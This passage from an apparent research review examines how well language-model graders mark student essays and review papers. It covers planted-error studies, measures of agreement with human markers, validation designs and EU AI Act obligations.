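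GPT-6 Sol lowered its marks more than the others did. It took off 5 points for the headline, 6 for the causal claim and 15 for the missing adjustment. These drops are probably real, because its repeated marks for the same project typically differed by only about 2 points. The 15-point drop equals about 16 of the rubric's 108 points. The rubric allots only 10 to the statistical model, so Sol must have deducted for the missing adjustment under several headings.

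The rubric may have kept the other drops small. It gives 10 points for presenting and explaining the results and 1 point for stating what the study estimates, but it has no item for whether the analysis is correct. A grader could detect the false causal claim, deduct only that 1 point, and still be following the rubric. The graders also read the files as text, without the finished paper or its figures, so they may not have seen the true main result.

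This is a single model-written project in one subject, not a student essay. No marker scored the altered copies, so we don't know how far each mark should have fallen. Four of the graders gave the original 98 or more, which suggests they were not checking any version very closely for faults.

### Planted errors in research papers

Research on automated peer review has used planted errors for longer. In 2023, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah prepared 13 short computer science papers with one error in each and asked GPT-4 to check them, and it found 7 of the errors. According to the *FLAWS* benchmark (2025), Liu and Shah also found that models did poorly when asked for a general review and better when asked specifically for errors.

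Errors were harder to detect in whole papers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the reasoning in nearly 150 papers and reported the result in their title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. *ProReviewer* (2026) reused 115 of these papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system tested, which ran on a small model, mentioned the error in 27% of them.

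Larger and newer models find far more. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. The figure was almost the same in psychology. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers, in areas such as statistics, causal inference and whether a measure captures what it claims to. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, the weakest system found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

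Detection rates depend heavily on how hard the errors are. Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the models found nearly all of them, so subtler errors, many of them deletions, had to replace it. Every system missed the same seven errors, and all seven were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A grader may similarly overlook that an essay on negative reinforcement never mentions punishment, because no sentence in the essay is false.

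A model that finds many planted errors can also make many other comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check whether the ones that matched no planted error were correct. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did check for false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers.

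None of these experiments used student essays in history, science, medicine or philosophy. Kabra and colleagues did insert falsehoods into school essays, but the falsehoods were unrelated to the essays' subjects, and they tested an older type of program.

The results don't carry over directly to essays, because most of the planted errors contradict something else in the same paper. A reader who doesn't know the subject can still notice that the abstract reports 84.8% and the table 81.8%. In the fluent paragraph on negative reinforcement, the definition and the example agree with each other and contradict only the textbook, so a grader has to know some psychology to see the mistake.

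The closest equivalent in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues is a false statement about what a cited work says. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found about 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% to 22% of these false statements, depending on the prompt. In machine learning, several systems found close to 60% of the false statements. The researchers think the models know the machine learning literature better. If so, a model should do well with the basic concepts of a first-year course, which every textbook covers, and less well with the specialised reading of a final-year essay.

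A test on real essays would have to plant misconceptions the way students hold them, with the false definition running through the whole essay. If a researcher changes only the definition on the first page, the correct example on the second page reveals the error. As in Nagl's proposal for law exams, a specialist should decide beforehand how many marks to deduct for the misconception, and a neutral rewrite should serve as the comparison.

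### Detecting an error and lowering the mark

How many errors a model finds depends partly on the prompt. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two older open-weight models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and claims. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell where the tables showed it rising.

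Newer models vary in how much they need such prompting. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested models on the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 53% with long, detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found about 60% with either prompt.

A model that finds an error may still leave the score almost unchanged. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) had three Claude models review several versions of 60 recent papers on machine learning and related subjects. In one version, five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. In another, the experiments section and every table were missing. Each review included a score from 0 to 100, and the table shows how far the average score fell.

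| Reviewer | One wrong number | Five wrong numbers | Evidence removed | Typical gap between two reviews of the same paper | Reviews quoting a wrong number (five planted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 91 of 98 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 92 of 100 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 98 of 100 |

More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the five wrong numbers, but scores fell by at most about 3 points. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers detected the errors but barely acted on them. Quoting a wrong number is weak evidence of detection, though, because a review could copy the number into its summary without detecting the error.

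The size of the drop is also hard to judge. Five numbers that are each off by a few points may warrant a correction rather than a much lower score, and no human reviewers scored the altered papers. The case is clearer for papers with no experiments or tables. They have lost most of what a reviewer is supposed to assess, yet Haiku's score didn't change and Opus's fell by only 6 points.

In an earlier trial, the researchers showed a model the correct paper and the version with five wrong numbers side by side. It preferred the correct one in 88% to 94% of pairs, and its reasons showed that it had compared the two and checked the arithmetic. The model could tell the versions apart, but when it reviewed a single paper, it had no second version to compare. Graders never have a corrected copy of a student's essay either.

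*ProReviewer* attributes some of its failures to errors that the system recorded in its log but left out of the final review. An essay grader could miss a false definition, detect it without mentioning it, or mention it without deducting marks. GPT-5.4 Mini did the last of these on the Thai bar exam, when it criticised the reasoning but gave credit for the right conclusion. These failures need different remedies, so a department that tests a grader should keep its comments and any reasoning it produces as well as its marks.

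### Invented sources and quotations

Chatbots sometimes invent references, and students who use them for writing may hand these in. Suppose an essay supports its account of seatbelt alarms with a quotation from a journal article that doesn't exist. A grader has to check whether the article exists and, if it does, whether it supports the claim and contains the quoted words. Without a search tool, the grader has only its memory, so it is hard for it to tell an invented article from a real one it has never encountered.

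Expert readers miss invented references too. Nguyen and Bagci cite a January 2026 report by GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, which found 100 hallucinations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

A rubric can make the problem worse. The rubric Alexander used gives 4 points for citing data, software and literature in the text and listing them in the proper format, and an invented reference can meet that criterion. One of the planted faults credited the paper's data to a different organisation from the one the script had downloaded them from. The average mark fell only from 95 to 93, even though the graders had both the paper and the script.

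Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether looking up sources helps models find errors in how a text reports real papers. None of the references was invented. The mildest errors slightly misquoted a figure, and the worst reversed the cited paper's conclusion. On astrophysics, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which must retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47% of these errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could use the same online archive but didn't have to, and found 27% with the detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 found 21% without tools or search.

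Skepthical lost its advantage on machine learning papers, where it found 53% of the citation errors, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found 58% to 60% without any search. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, which may explain part of its lead in astrophysics. The results suggest that retrieval helps most where the model's own knowledge is limited, and that an optional search tool helps much less than a required search step.

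Search can also make a grader more likely to accept correct statements. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) graded short factual answers written by AI systems. Their grader accepted answers that matched a reference answer and checked the rest against Wikipedia passages, retrieved using only the question so that the answer couldn't influence the search. They compared it with graders that had only the reference answers.

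The best of those took an average of 0.198 off the score of a correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the reference list was incomplete. With the retrieved evidence, the loss fell to 0.082, but the average score for wrong answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. For essays, this kind of search might help a student who gives a correct example that isn't in the answer key, such as the rider who releases the pressure on a horse's sides. The study gives no reason to expect it to catch more false statements.

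### Mistakes in the grader's own feedback

Graders also make factual mistakes. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 students took at the University of Munich in January 2024. Although GPT-4 had the correct solutions and the scoring guidelines, 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained at least one error, including explanations that would mislead a first-year student. The table lists the most common kinds of error.

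| Mistake | Pieces of feedback |
|---|---|
| Took quartiles from an earlier table instead of the new one | 34 |
| Treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children | 30 |
| Showed one formula for chi-squared and explained a different one | 14 |
| Rejected "0.3021 euros" because the solution said "30 cents" | 10 |
| Confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with purely nominal ones | 8 |
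| Left out that Spearman's correlation suits ordinal variables | 6 |

The first two kinds each come from a single question, so checking the feedback on a few scripts would have exposed both. GPT-4 rarely made things up entirely, with fewer than five cases. In a question about cat and dog ownership, it added birds and fish, and in another it produced an unrelated sentence about disability support services.

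Of the 167 errors, 137 were in feedback on wrong answers. Errors appeared in 11% of the feedback on wrong answers and under 3% of the feedback on right ones, so the students who most needed a correct explanation were the most likely to get a faulty one. Students can catch an error such as treating 30 cents and 0.30 euros as different amounts. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent but wrong explanations of concepts, because students who haven't yet learned what an ordinal variable is can't tell that the explanation is wrong. In a survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful.

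GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but models reviewing work in more recent studies still invent content. In Alharbi's experiment, half of the reviews based on text alone described figures that the models never received, even though the prompt told them to say when they couldn't assess a figure.

Feedback that gives undeserved credit may do more harm than feedback that is too harsh, because students have no reason to question it. *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, by Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues, studied 60 eighth-graders who wrote science essays about roller coasters and then revised them. PyrEval, an older type of program, gave them feedback on which of six key ideas their essays contained. It got 91 of 360 judgements wrong, crediting a missing idea in 67 and overlooking one that was present in 24.

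Students revised the passage in 22 of the 24 cases where the program had missed their idea, but in only 15 of the 67 where it had credited an idea they hadn't expressed. Students who didn't revise after false credit scored slightly lower on a later test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, a student who gets a high mark for a fluent but wrong account of negative reinforcement would have no prompt to look the term up again.

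When a model and a human marker disagree, the human may be wrong. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked university homework more strictly than the human marker did. A question-by-question comparison showed that this was mostly because the marker had missed real errors, and only partly because the models had flagged errors that weren't there. This is some of the best evidence that models can find mistakes in real students' work, though it comes from homework problems, not essays.

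### Information that doesn't reach the score

When a mark doesn't fall after a planted error, the model may be unable to tell that the statement is false, or it may have that information but not use it when it produces the mark. A better model or a reference solution would help with the first problem. The second might need only a different prompt or a different way of getting the mark from the model.

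Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for such unused information in Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The models scored 1,600 short summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria that experts had also used to rate them. The criterion closest to accuracy was consistency, meaning that no statement in the summary contradicts the article.

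As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Haldar and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model gave its score and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break them down into simpler components. They kept the few dozen components that were active mainly on good summaries or mainly on bad ones, then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from them. They used 1,280 summaries to build the probe and the other 320 to test it.

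The table shows agreement with the experts on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Criterion | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |

The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did. Their advantage was largest on fluency, but the summaries were entirely in lower case and the rubric asked for text without formatting problems, so the models may have penalised the lower case when the experts did not. On consistency, the criterion that matters most for accuracy, Qwen's probe did better than its score and Gemma's did worse.

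The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the models were given none. Part of the gain may come from learning how the experts used the scale. The training and test summaries could also cover the same articles, which may have helped the probes. And a model can check a summary against the article in the prompt, but it has to check a psychology essay against what it learned in training.

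Even so, the study shows that a poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. Suppose a grader gives the same mark to two essays that differ only in whether they define negative reinforcement correctly. If a probe of the model's activations could tell the two apart across many such pairs, the model would be encoding the difference without using it in its grades. Haldar and colleagues did not test this on essays, and outsiders can't apply their method to commercial models such as Claude and GPT because the companies don't give access to the activations.

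A cruder test works with any model. After the grader has marked an essay, the examiner can ask it in a separate conversation whether the essay's definition of negative reinforcement is correct. If it answers no but gave the essay a high mark, it could judge the definition but didn't use that judgement in marking. If it wrongly answers yes, the problem is more likely to be its knowledge of psychology or its reading of the essay.

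## What agreement with human marks can and cannot show

Few researchers have asked a grader separately whether an essay's definition is correct. Most compare the grader's marks with human marks, and what that comparison can show depends first on how well the human markers agree with one another.

### How closely markers agree

Corsi and colleagues take their benchmark for human agreement from two older British studies. Dracup (1997) found that first and second markers' scores on a UK psychology degree had correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory units. Correlations in optional units were lower, and some were too weak to distinguish from chance. Laming (1990) had pairs of markers score university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and their correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

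Law markers disagree about as much. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a marking guide. The reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula for averaging k markers whose individual reliability is r:

$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{17 \times 0.58}{1 + 16 \times 0.58} = 0.96$$

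One professor's generosity to a particular essay cancels another's severity, so the average settles down even though the individuals disagree.

Matching one marker is therefore a different standard from matching a panel. Suppose a grader gave every law essay the mark that a very large panel would agree on. Its correlation with a single professor would be only √0.58, or 0.76, because that professor's marks contain errors that no grader could predict. Its correlation with the average of the 17 would be 0.98. A correlation of 0.76 is therefore as good as possible when the standard is one professor, but mediocre when it is the average of the 17.

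Researchers sometimes mix the two standards. For example, the BenGER grader's correlation of 0.76 on German case solutions was with the average of three markers, while the reliability of a single marker was 0.63. Comparing these figures makes the grader look better than a human marker, because the average of three markers is easier to predict than one person's marks. By the formula above, that average has a reliability of 0.84, so we would expect the grader's correlation with a single marker to be about 0.76 × √(0.63/0.84), or 0.66, which is roughly what another marker would achieve.

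Averaging doesn't remove errors that the markers share. If all 17 professors preferred elegant prose, the average would contain that preference in full. Nagl cites evidence, for example, that markers give higher marks to essays with legible handwriting. A reliability of 0.96 means that another 17 similar professors would produce nearly the same marks, but it doesn't show that the marks measure knowledge of law.

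### A grader that reads only fluency

We can now work out how well a grader could agree with markers without checking any facts. Suppose that students' knowledge and the fluency of their writing correlate at 0.6, that human marks correlate at 0.8 with knowledge, and that the markers' errors are unrelated to fluency. The marks are then connected to fluency only through knowledge, so we can multiply the two correlations:

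$$r_{\text{fluency, marks}} = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

A grader that measured fluency perfectly and ignored the subject would correlate with the human marks at 0.48, about as well as Dracup's least consistent pairs of markers agreed with each other.

Some published graders do no better than the imaginary grader, whose correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a rank correlation slightly above 0.46 if marks follow a bell curve. At Nottingham, the rank correlations between the three models' marks and the markers' were 0.46 (only just below the imaginary grader's), 0.44 and 0.43. At Manchester Metropolitan they were 0.43, 0.35 and 0.34. The models may not have marked only for fluency, but their agreement with the markers can't rule it out. The models were clearly ahead of the imaginary grader only at Cambridge, where the figures ranged from 0.58 to 0.67.

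The 0.6 and 0.8 are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation between knowledge and fluency in these assignments. The table shows how well the fluency-only grader would do under other assumptions.

| Knowledge and fluency correlate at | Marks and knowledge correlate at 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

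The assumption that markers' errors are unrelated to fluency is also generous to the markers. Suppose instead that they give fluency a weight of 0.2 and knowledge a weight of 0.7. Their marks still correlate with knowledge at 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.82. But the fluency-only grader's scores now correlate with their marks at 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, which is within the range of the Cambridge results.

High correlations are much harder to explain by fluency alone. On the four American law exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric. For a grader that judged only fluency to reach 0.93, fluency and knowledge would have to correlate at 0.93 or more, even if the professor's marks measured knowledge perfectly. If those marks correlated with knowledge at 0.9, reaching 0.78 would require fluency and knowledge to correlate at 0.87 or more. Such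 a close link seems implausible for law students, and it wouldn't explain why the rubric helped.

A grader that is only partly distracted by fluency is harder to exclude. With the original figures of 0.6 and 0.8, a grader that responded only to knowledge would correlate with the markers at 0.80. One that gave knowledge and fluency equal weight would reach

$$0.8 \times \frac{1 + 0.6}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.6}} = 0.72$$

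So giving half its weight to fluency lowers the grader's agreement with human marks by only 0.08. Yet it would give the same mark to a student who understood negative reinforcement but wrote badly and to one who confused it with punishment but wrote well, if each student's strength was as great as their weakness. Even with perfect human marks, this grader's agreement couldn't exceed 0.89. On these assumptions, the best law result is too high to have come from such a grader, but the weakest isn't.

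Chen and colleagues built simple programs that read only the surface form of a text and tested them on five public collections of labelled answers used to check models that evaluate text. Given pairs of answers, the programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in one well-known collection. A model that agrees with such labels may be responding to the same surface differences.

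### What each kind of study could have detected

A bad grader might mark only fluency, or might give credit for expected terms and points whether or not the student uses them correctly. The table shows which kinds of study would probably have exposed each type of grader.

| Kind of study | Fluency-only grader | Term-matching grader |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, including ones that contradict the key | Yes | Yes, because the contradictory answers use the right terms |
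| General writing tests | No, because fluency is part of the construct | No, because there is little subject matter to get wrong |
| Separate scores for content and language | Yes, if researchers compare the two | No |
| Psychology assignments | Perhaps at Cambridge | No |
| Law exams with a rubric | Yes | Only if researchers read individual answers |
| Reworded texts with the same facts | Yes | No |
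| Planted errors, with the mark recorded | Yes | Yes, if the false statement keeps the terms |

Only short answers and planted errors would have exposed both graders. The short answers were a few sentences long, and the planted-error experiments mostly used research papers. The law exams come closest to a long student essay that depends on knowledge, but the Polish judgments suggest that they would not expose the term-matching grader.

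Most other research wouldn't have revealed what was wrong with either grader. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, a December 2025 synthesis of 65 studies, classifies 55 of them as dealing with language-learning tasks. Only 7 used essays meant to assess knowledge of a course's subject, and the other 3 were mixed or unclear.

Reported agreement also varies widely. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, and QWK varied slightly more. Results could vary as much within one study as between studies. In one study, QWK went from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. In another, correlations went from 0.05 to 0.83 depending on the model. Selected figures could therefore support either the claim that graders work or the claim that they don't.

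Some of this variation comes from how researchers reported their results: some gave an average or a range, and others gave only their best figure. The synthesis suggests that computer scientists, who usually want to improve a model, are more likely to report the best case. It gives no overall average because the studies were too different. It found that many of the figures fell below 0.70, a QWK that testing specialists recommended in 2012 for automated scoring.

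The highest correlation in the synthesis, 0.91, comes from one of its seven studies of subject essays, in which GPT-4 marked secondary-school physics. This is encouraging, because a grader that judged only fluency would be unlikely to reach it. But the human marks covered writing proficiency as well as physics, so the figure doesn't show how well GPT-4 judged the physics alone. The synthesis also covers research only up to August 2025, mostly on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old.

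### Marks that repeat, and models that agree

A grader that gives the same mark every time looks dependable, but repetition reveals only its random error. Suppose a grader marks an essay 8 marks too low on average, and its marks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error after averaging k runs is

$$\sqrt{8^2 + \frac{3^2}{k}}$$

Averaging nine runs makes the mark almost perfectly stable but reduces the typical error only from 8.5 marks to 8.1.

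Sunkavalli tested 12 models. On the Brazilian practice essays, marking an essay once or twice was enough to make a model's score highly repeatable. But even after averaging three runs, the models were less accurate than a second trained marker on three of four sets of American school essays. All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores on the Brazilian essays, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

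Models that compare answers can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine companies in about 541,000 judgements. Two models already in commercial use repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, partly because they consistently and strongly favoured answers in a particular position in the prompt.

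Agreement among several models is no better as evidence when they make the same errors, as they did on the psychology assignments. The three Thai bar examiners had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.36, less than half the figure for the three leading models. But the models may have agreed because they learned from similar texts and followed the reference solution in the same way, so their higher agreement does not show that they were better judges of Thai law. The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on the answers where the marking regulation was explicit, so much of their disagreement came from a question the rules left open.

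Some researchers don't compare models with people. Nagl describes a benchmark based on Brazilian exams for judges in which the only check on the grader was its agreement with other language models. That agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it would have been just as high if every model had made the same mistakes.

### When a better QWK means worse marks

After the researchers stretched Claude's compressed marks for the psychology assignments, QWK rose but so did the average error. This happens because the two measures favour different amounts of spread. For marks on a fine scale,

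$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,r\,s_g\,s_m}{s_g^2 + s_m^2 + d^2}$$

where r is the correlation between grader and marker, s_g and s_m are the standard deviations of their marks, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.4, the marker's standard deviation is 10 and the averages are equal. Stretching the grader's marks changes only s_g.

| Spread of the grader's marks (s_g) | QWK | Typical error (RMSE) |
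|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same mark for everyone) | 0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 11.0 |

QWK is highest when the grader's marks are as spread out as the marker's. The error is smallest when the spread is r × s_m, which is 4 here. At a spread of 10, the grader has the best QWK in the table but a larger typical error than someone who gives every student the average mark. The ranking is the same at every spread above 0, so widening the spread does not make the grader any better at telling which essays are better.

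A department that sees only the QWK would choose the last row. One that sees only the error might choose the second row, where the best and worst students get similar marks. Only a higher correlation is a real improvement.

### Small samples and narrow ranges

A small sample can produce a high correlation by chance. If researchers find a correlation of 0.60 in 20 essays, the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, which includes the fluency-only grader's 0.48. With 200 essays, the interval is 0.50 to 0.68. The interval excludes 0.48 only with about 136 essays or more, several times more than many classroom studies use.

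Correlation also depends on how widely the marks vary. Suppose a grader's marks differ from the human markers' by a random error with a standard deviation of 7. In a class where the markers' marks have a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 10/√(10² + 7²), or 0.82. In a more uniform class with a standard deviation of 5, it is 0.58. The grader is equally accurate in both classes, but a reader who compared only the correlations would think it was much less accurate in the second.

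A wide range of marks can make a grader look better than it is. Excellent scripts are easy to tell from hopeless ones, so a sample with many of both yields a high correlation even if the grader can't separate a 58 from a 65. A sample can also lack the cases that matter. Nagl notes that one grader of Brazilian bar exam answers was tested on three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed. A grader that passed everyone would have made no pass or fail errors on them.

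### Four versions of every essay

A larger sample of ordinary scripts would give narrower intervals, but it still wouldn't show what a grader responds to. Researchers need essays in which accuracy and fluency vary separately to show that. They can write four versions of each essay, as with this definition of negative reinforcement.

| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Negative reinforcement is when something bad stops because you did something, so you do that thing more." | "Negative reinforcement it is when a bad thing stop because you did something, so you do that thing more." |
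| Inaccurate | "Negative reinforcement is when something bad happens because you did something, so you do that thing less." | "Negative reinforcement it is when a bad thing happen because you did something, so you do that thing less." |

The accurate and inaccurate sentences have the same length and differ in only two words, so a grader can't tell them apart by length, grammar or the number of technical terms. As in any planted-error test, the misconception would have to run through the whole essay, and the baseline would have to be a neutral rewrite. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the four versions of each research paper differed only in style, so the study had no equivalent of the table's second row.

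Let AF and AC be the marks for the accurate fluent and accurate clumsy versions, and IF and IC the marks for the inaccurate ones. Then

$$\text{content effect} = \frac{AF + AC}{2} - \frac{IF + IC}{2}$$

$$\text{language effect} = \frac{AF + IF}{2} - \frac{AC + IC}{2}$$

Here are invented marks out of 100 for one essay, from a panel of markers and three graders.

| | AF | AC | IF | IC | Content effect | Language effect |
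|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 72 | 68 | 48 | 45 | 23.5 | 3.5 |
| Grader P | 66 | 58 | 63 | 55 | 3 | 8 |
| Grader Q | 66 | 64 | 54 | 52 | 12 | 2 |
| Grader R | 70 | 55 | 50 | 48 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

For the panel, the content effect is (72 + 68)/2 − (48 + 45)/2, or 70 − 46.5 = 23.5. The language effect is (72 + 48)/2 − (68 + 45)/2, or 60 − 56.5 = 3.5. The panel's language effect isn't zero because university criteria usually give some credit for style, so a grader's language effect should be compared with the panel's, not with zero.

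Grader P gives the fluent wrong essay 63 and the clumsy correct one 58, which reverses the panel's order. In a class where every fluent essay was correct and every clumsy one wrong, P would rank the students as the panel did, so an ordinary comparison with human marks would not reveal the problem.

Grader Q uses a narrower range of marks than the panel, and accuracy affects its marks only half as much. But accuracy affects Q's marks six times as much as language does, which is close to the panel's ratio. A department could probably correct Q's marks by rescaling them.

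Grader R's averages look similar to Q's on content, but R has a different fault that they don't show. Accuracy adds 20 marks to a fluent essay (70 against 50) but only 7 to a clumsy one (55 against 48), so R gives students who write badly little credit for being right. Researchers should therefore report the difference between these gains along with the two effects.

Chen and colleagues prove that combining the effects in one score can't work. A grader that never changes its verdict correctly ignores every irrelevant edit but misses every relevant one, and a grader that changes its verdict after every edit does the opposite. Any score that weights the two abilities equally would rate these useless graders the same.

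Their experiment suggests that real models are closer to the first kind. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and people decided which edits should change the verdict. The models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. They were also worse at noticing edits that made a claim more definite than edits that made it cover more cases. A psychology test should therefore include errors of degree, such as a student's claim that punishment always reduces a behaviour, as well as swapped definitions.

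### Markers, unusual answers and local essays

A panel has to mark the four versions too, and no marker should see two versions of the same essay, because comparing them would reveal the experiment. Suppose a department has 12 markers and 40 essays, which makes 160 scripts. It could divide the markers into four groups of three and have each group mark one version of every essay, mixing the versions so that no two groups mark the same script. Every script would then have three independent marks, and each marker would read 40 scripts, which would take about 13 hours at 20 minutes a script.

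The markers must not see the grader's marks first. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The experimenters told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI, and their marks ended up 22% further from the right one. When it was too generous, they corrected it equally whether they thought it came from AI or a colleague.

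The test also needs correct answers the examiner didn't expect. For example, a student might argue, as some psychologists have in print, that the line between positive and negative reinforcement is unclear, because turning up the heating both adds warmth and removes cold. A grader that compares the essay with a standard definition could treat this as a mistake. The department could collect a dozen such essays, have the panel mark them, and check whether the grader marks them lower than standard essays the panel rated the same. Twelve essays are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to reveal a grader that rejects them all.

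The panel may not agree on a single mark for these essays, and it doesn't have to. Where several marks are defensible, Nagl recommends accepting all of them. Nagl cites research in which models chosen for how well they agreed with one forced label performed up to 31% worse.

All of this has to use the department's own essays. Corsi and colleagues conclude that validation elsewhere, "however rigorous, licenses nothing locally", because the same models with the same prompts did much better at one university than at another. Nagl adds that the essays used to adjust a grader must be separate from those used to test it. If the department wants to use the grader on next year's questions, the two sets should also answer different questions, not just come from different students.

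A single test doesn't stay valid, because companies update and withdraw their models. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the scores shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched models between two years would have seen its students' scores rise or fall even if their writing hadn't changed. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. One model became unavailable during the study. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 local essays with human marks could correct most of the correctable error. This fixes harshness, as adding points did for Claude, but it doesn't make a model detect false definitions.

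### What EU law will require

In the European Union, some of this testing will become a legal duty. The AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including software that marks essays, as high-risk. These systems are allowed, but the company providing the system and the university using it have extra obligations.

These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance.

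Nagl lists the duties of providers and universities. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, and keep it accurate, robust against manipulation and open to human oversight. The system must also log what it does. A university must keep the logs, tell students that it is using the system on them, and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene. A public university must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Students will be able to demand an explanation of the system's part in a decision about them.

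Having an academic sign off the marks doesn't remove these duties. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its purpose, regardless of human involvement. There is an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but Nagl thinks a system that proposes a mark is unlikely to qualify, because the proposal influences the examiner's decision.

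A general chatbot is a less obvious case. Under the draft guidelines, the purpose that counts is the one the provider defines, which might not include marking. But if a university turns such a chatbot into a marking system, the Act can make the university responsible as that system's provider.

The law requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the measures used, but it doesn't prescribe a measure for essay marking. A provider could therefore declare a QWK against human marks, the measure most researchers report. To find out whether the system would catch a false definition, a university would have to ask for the results of a test that includes false definitions, or run one itself.
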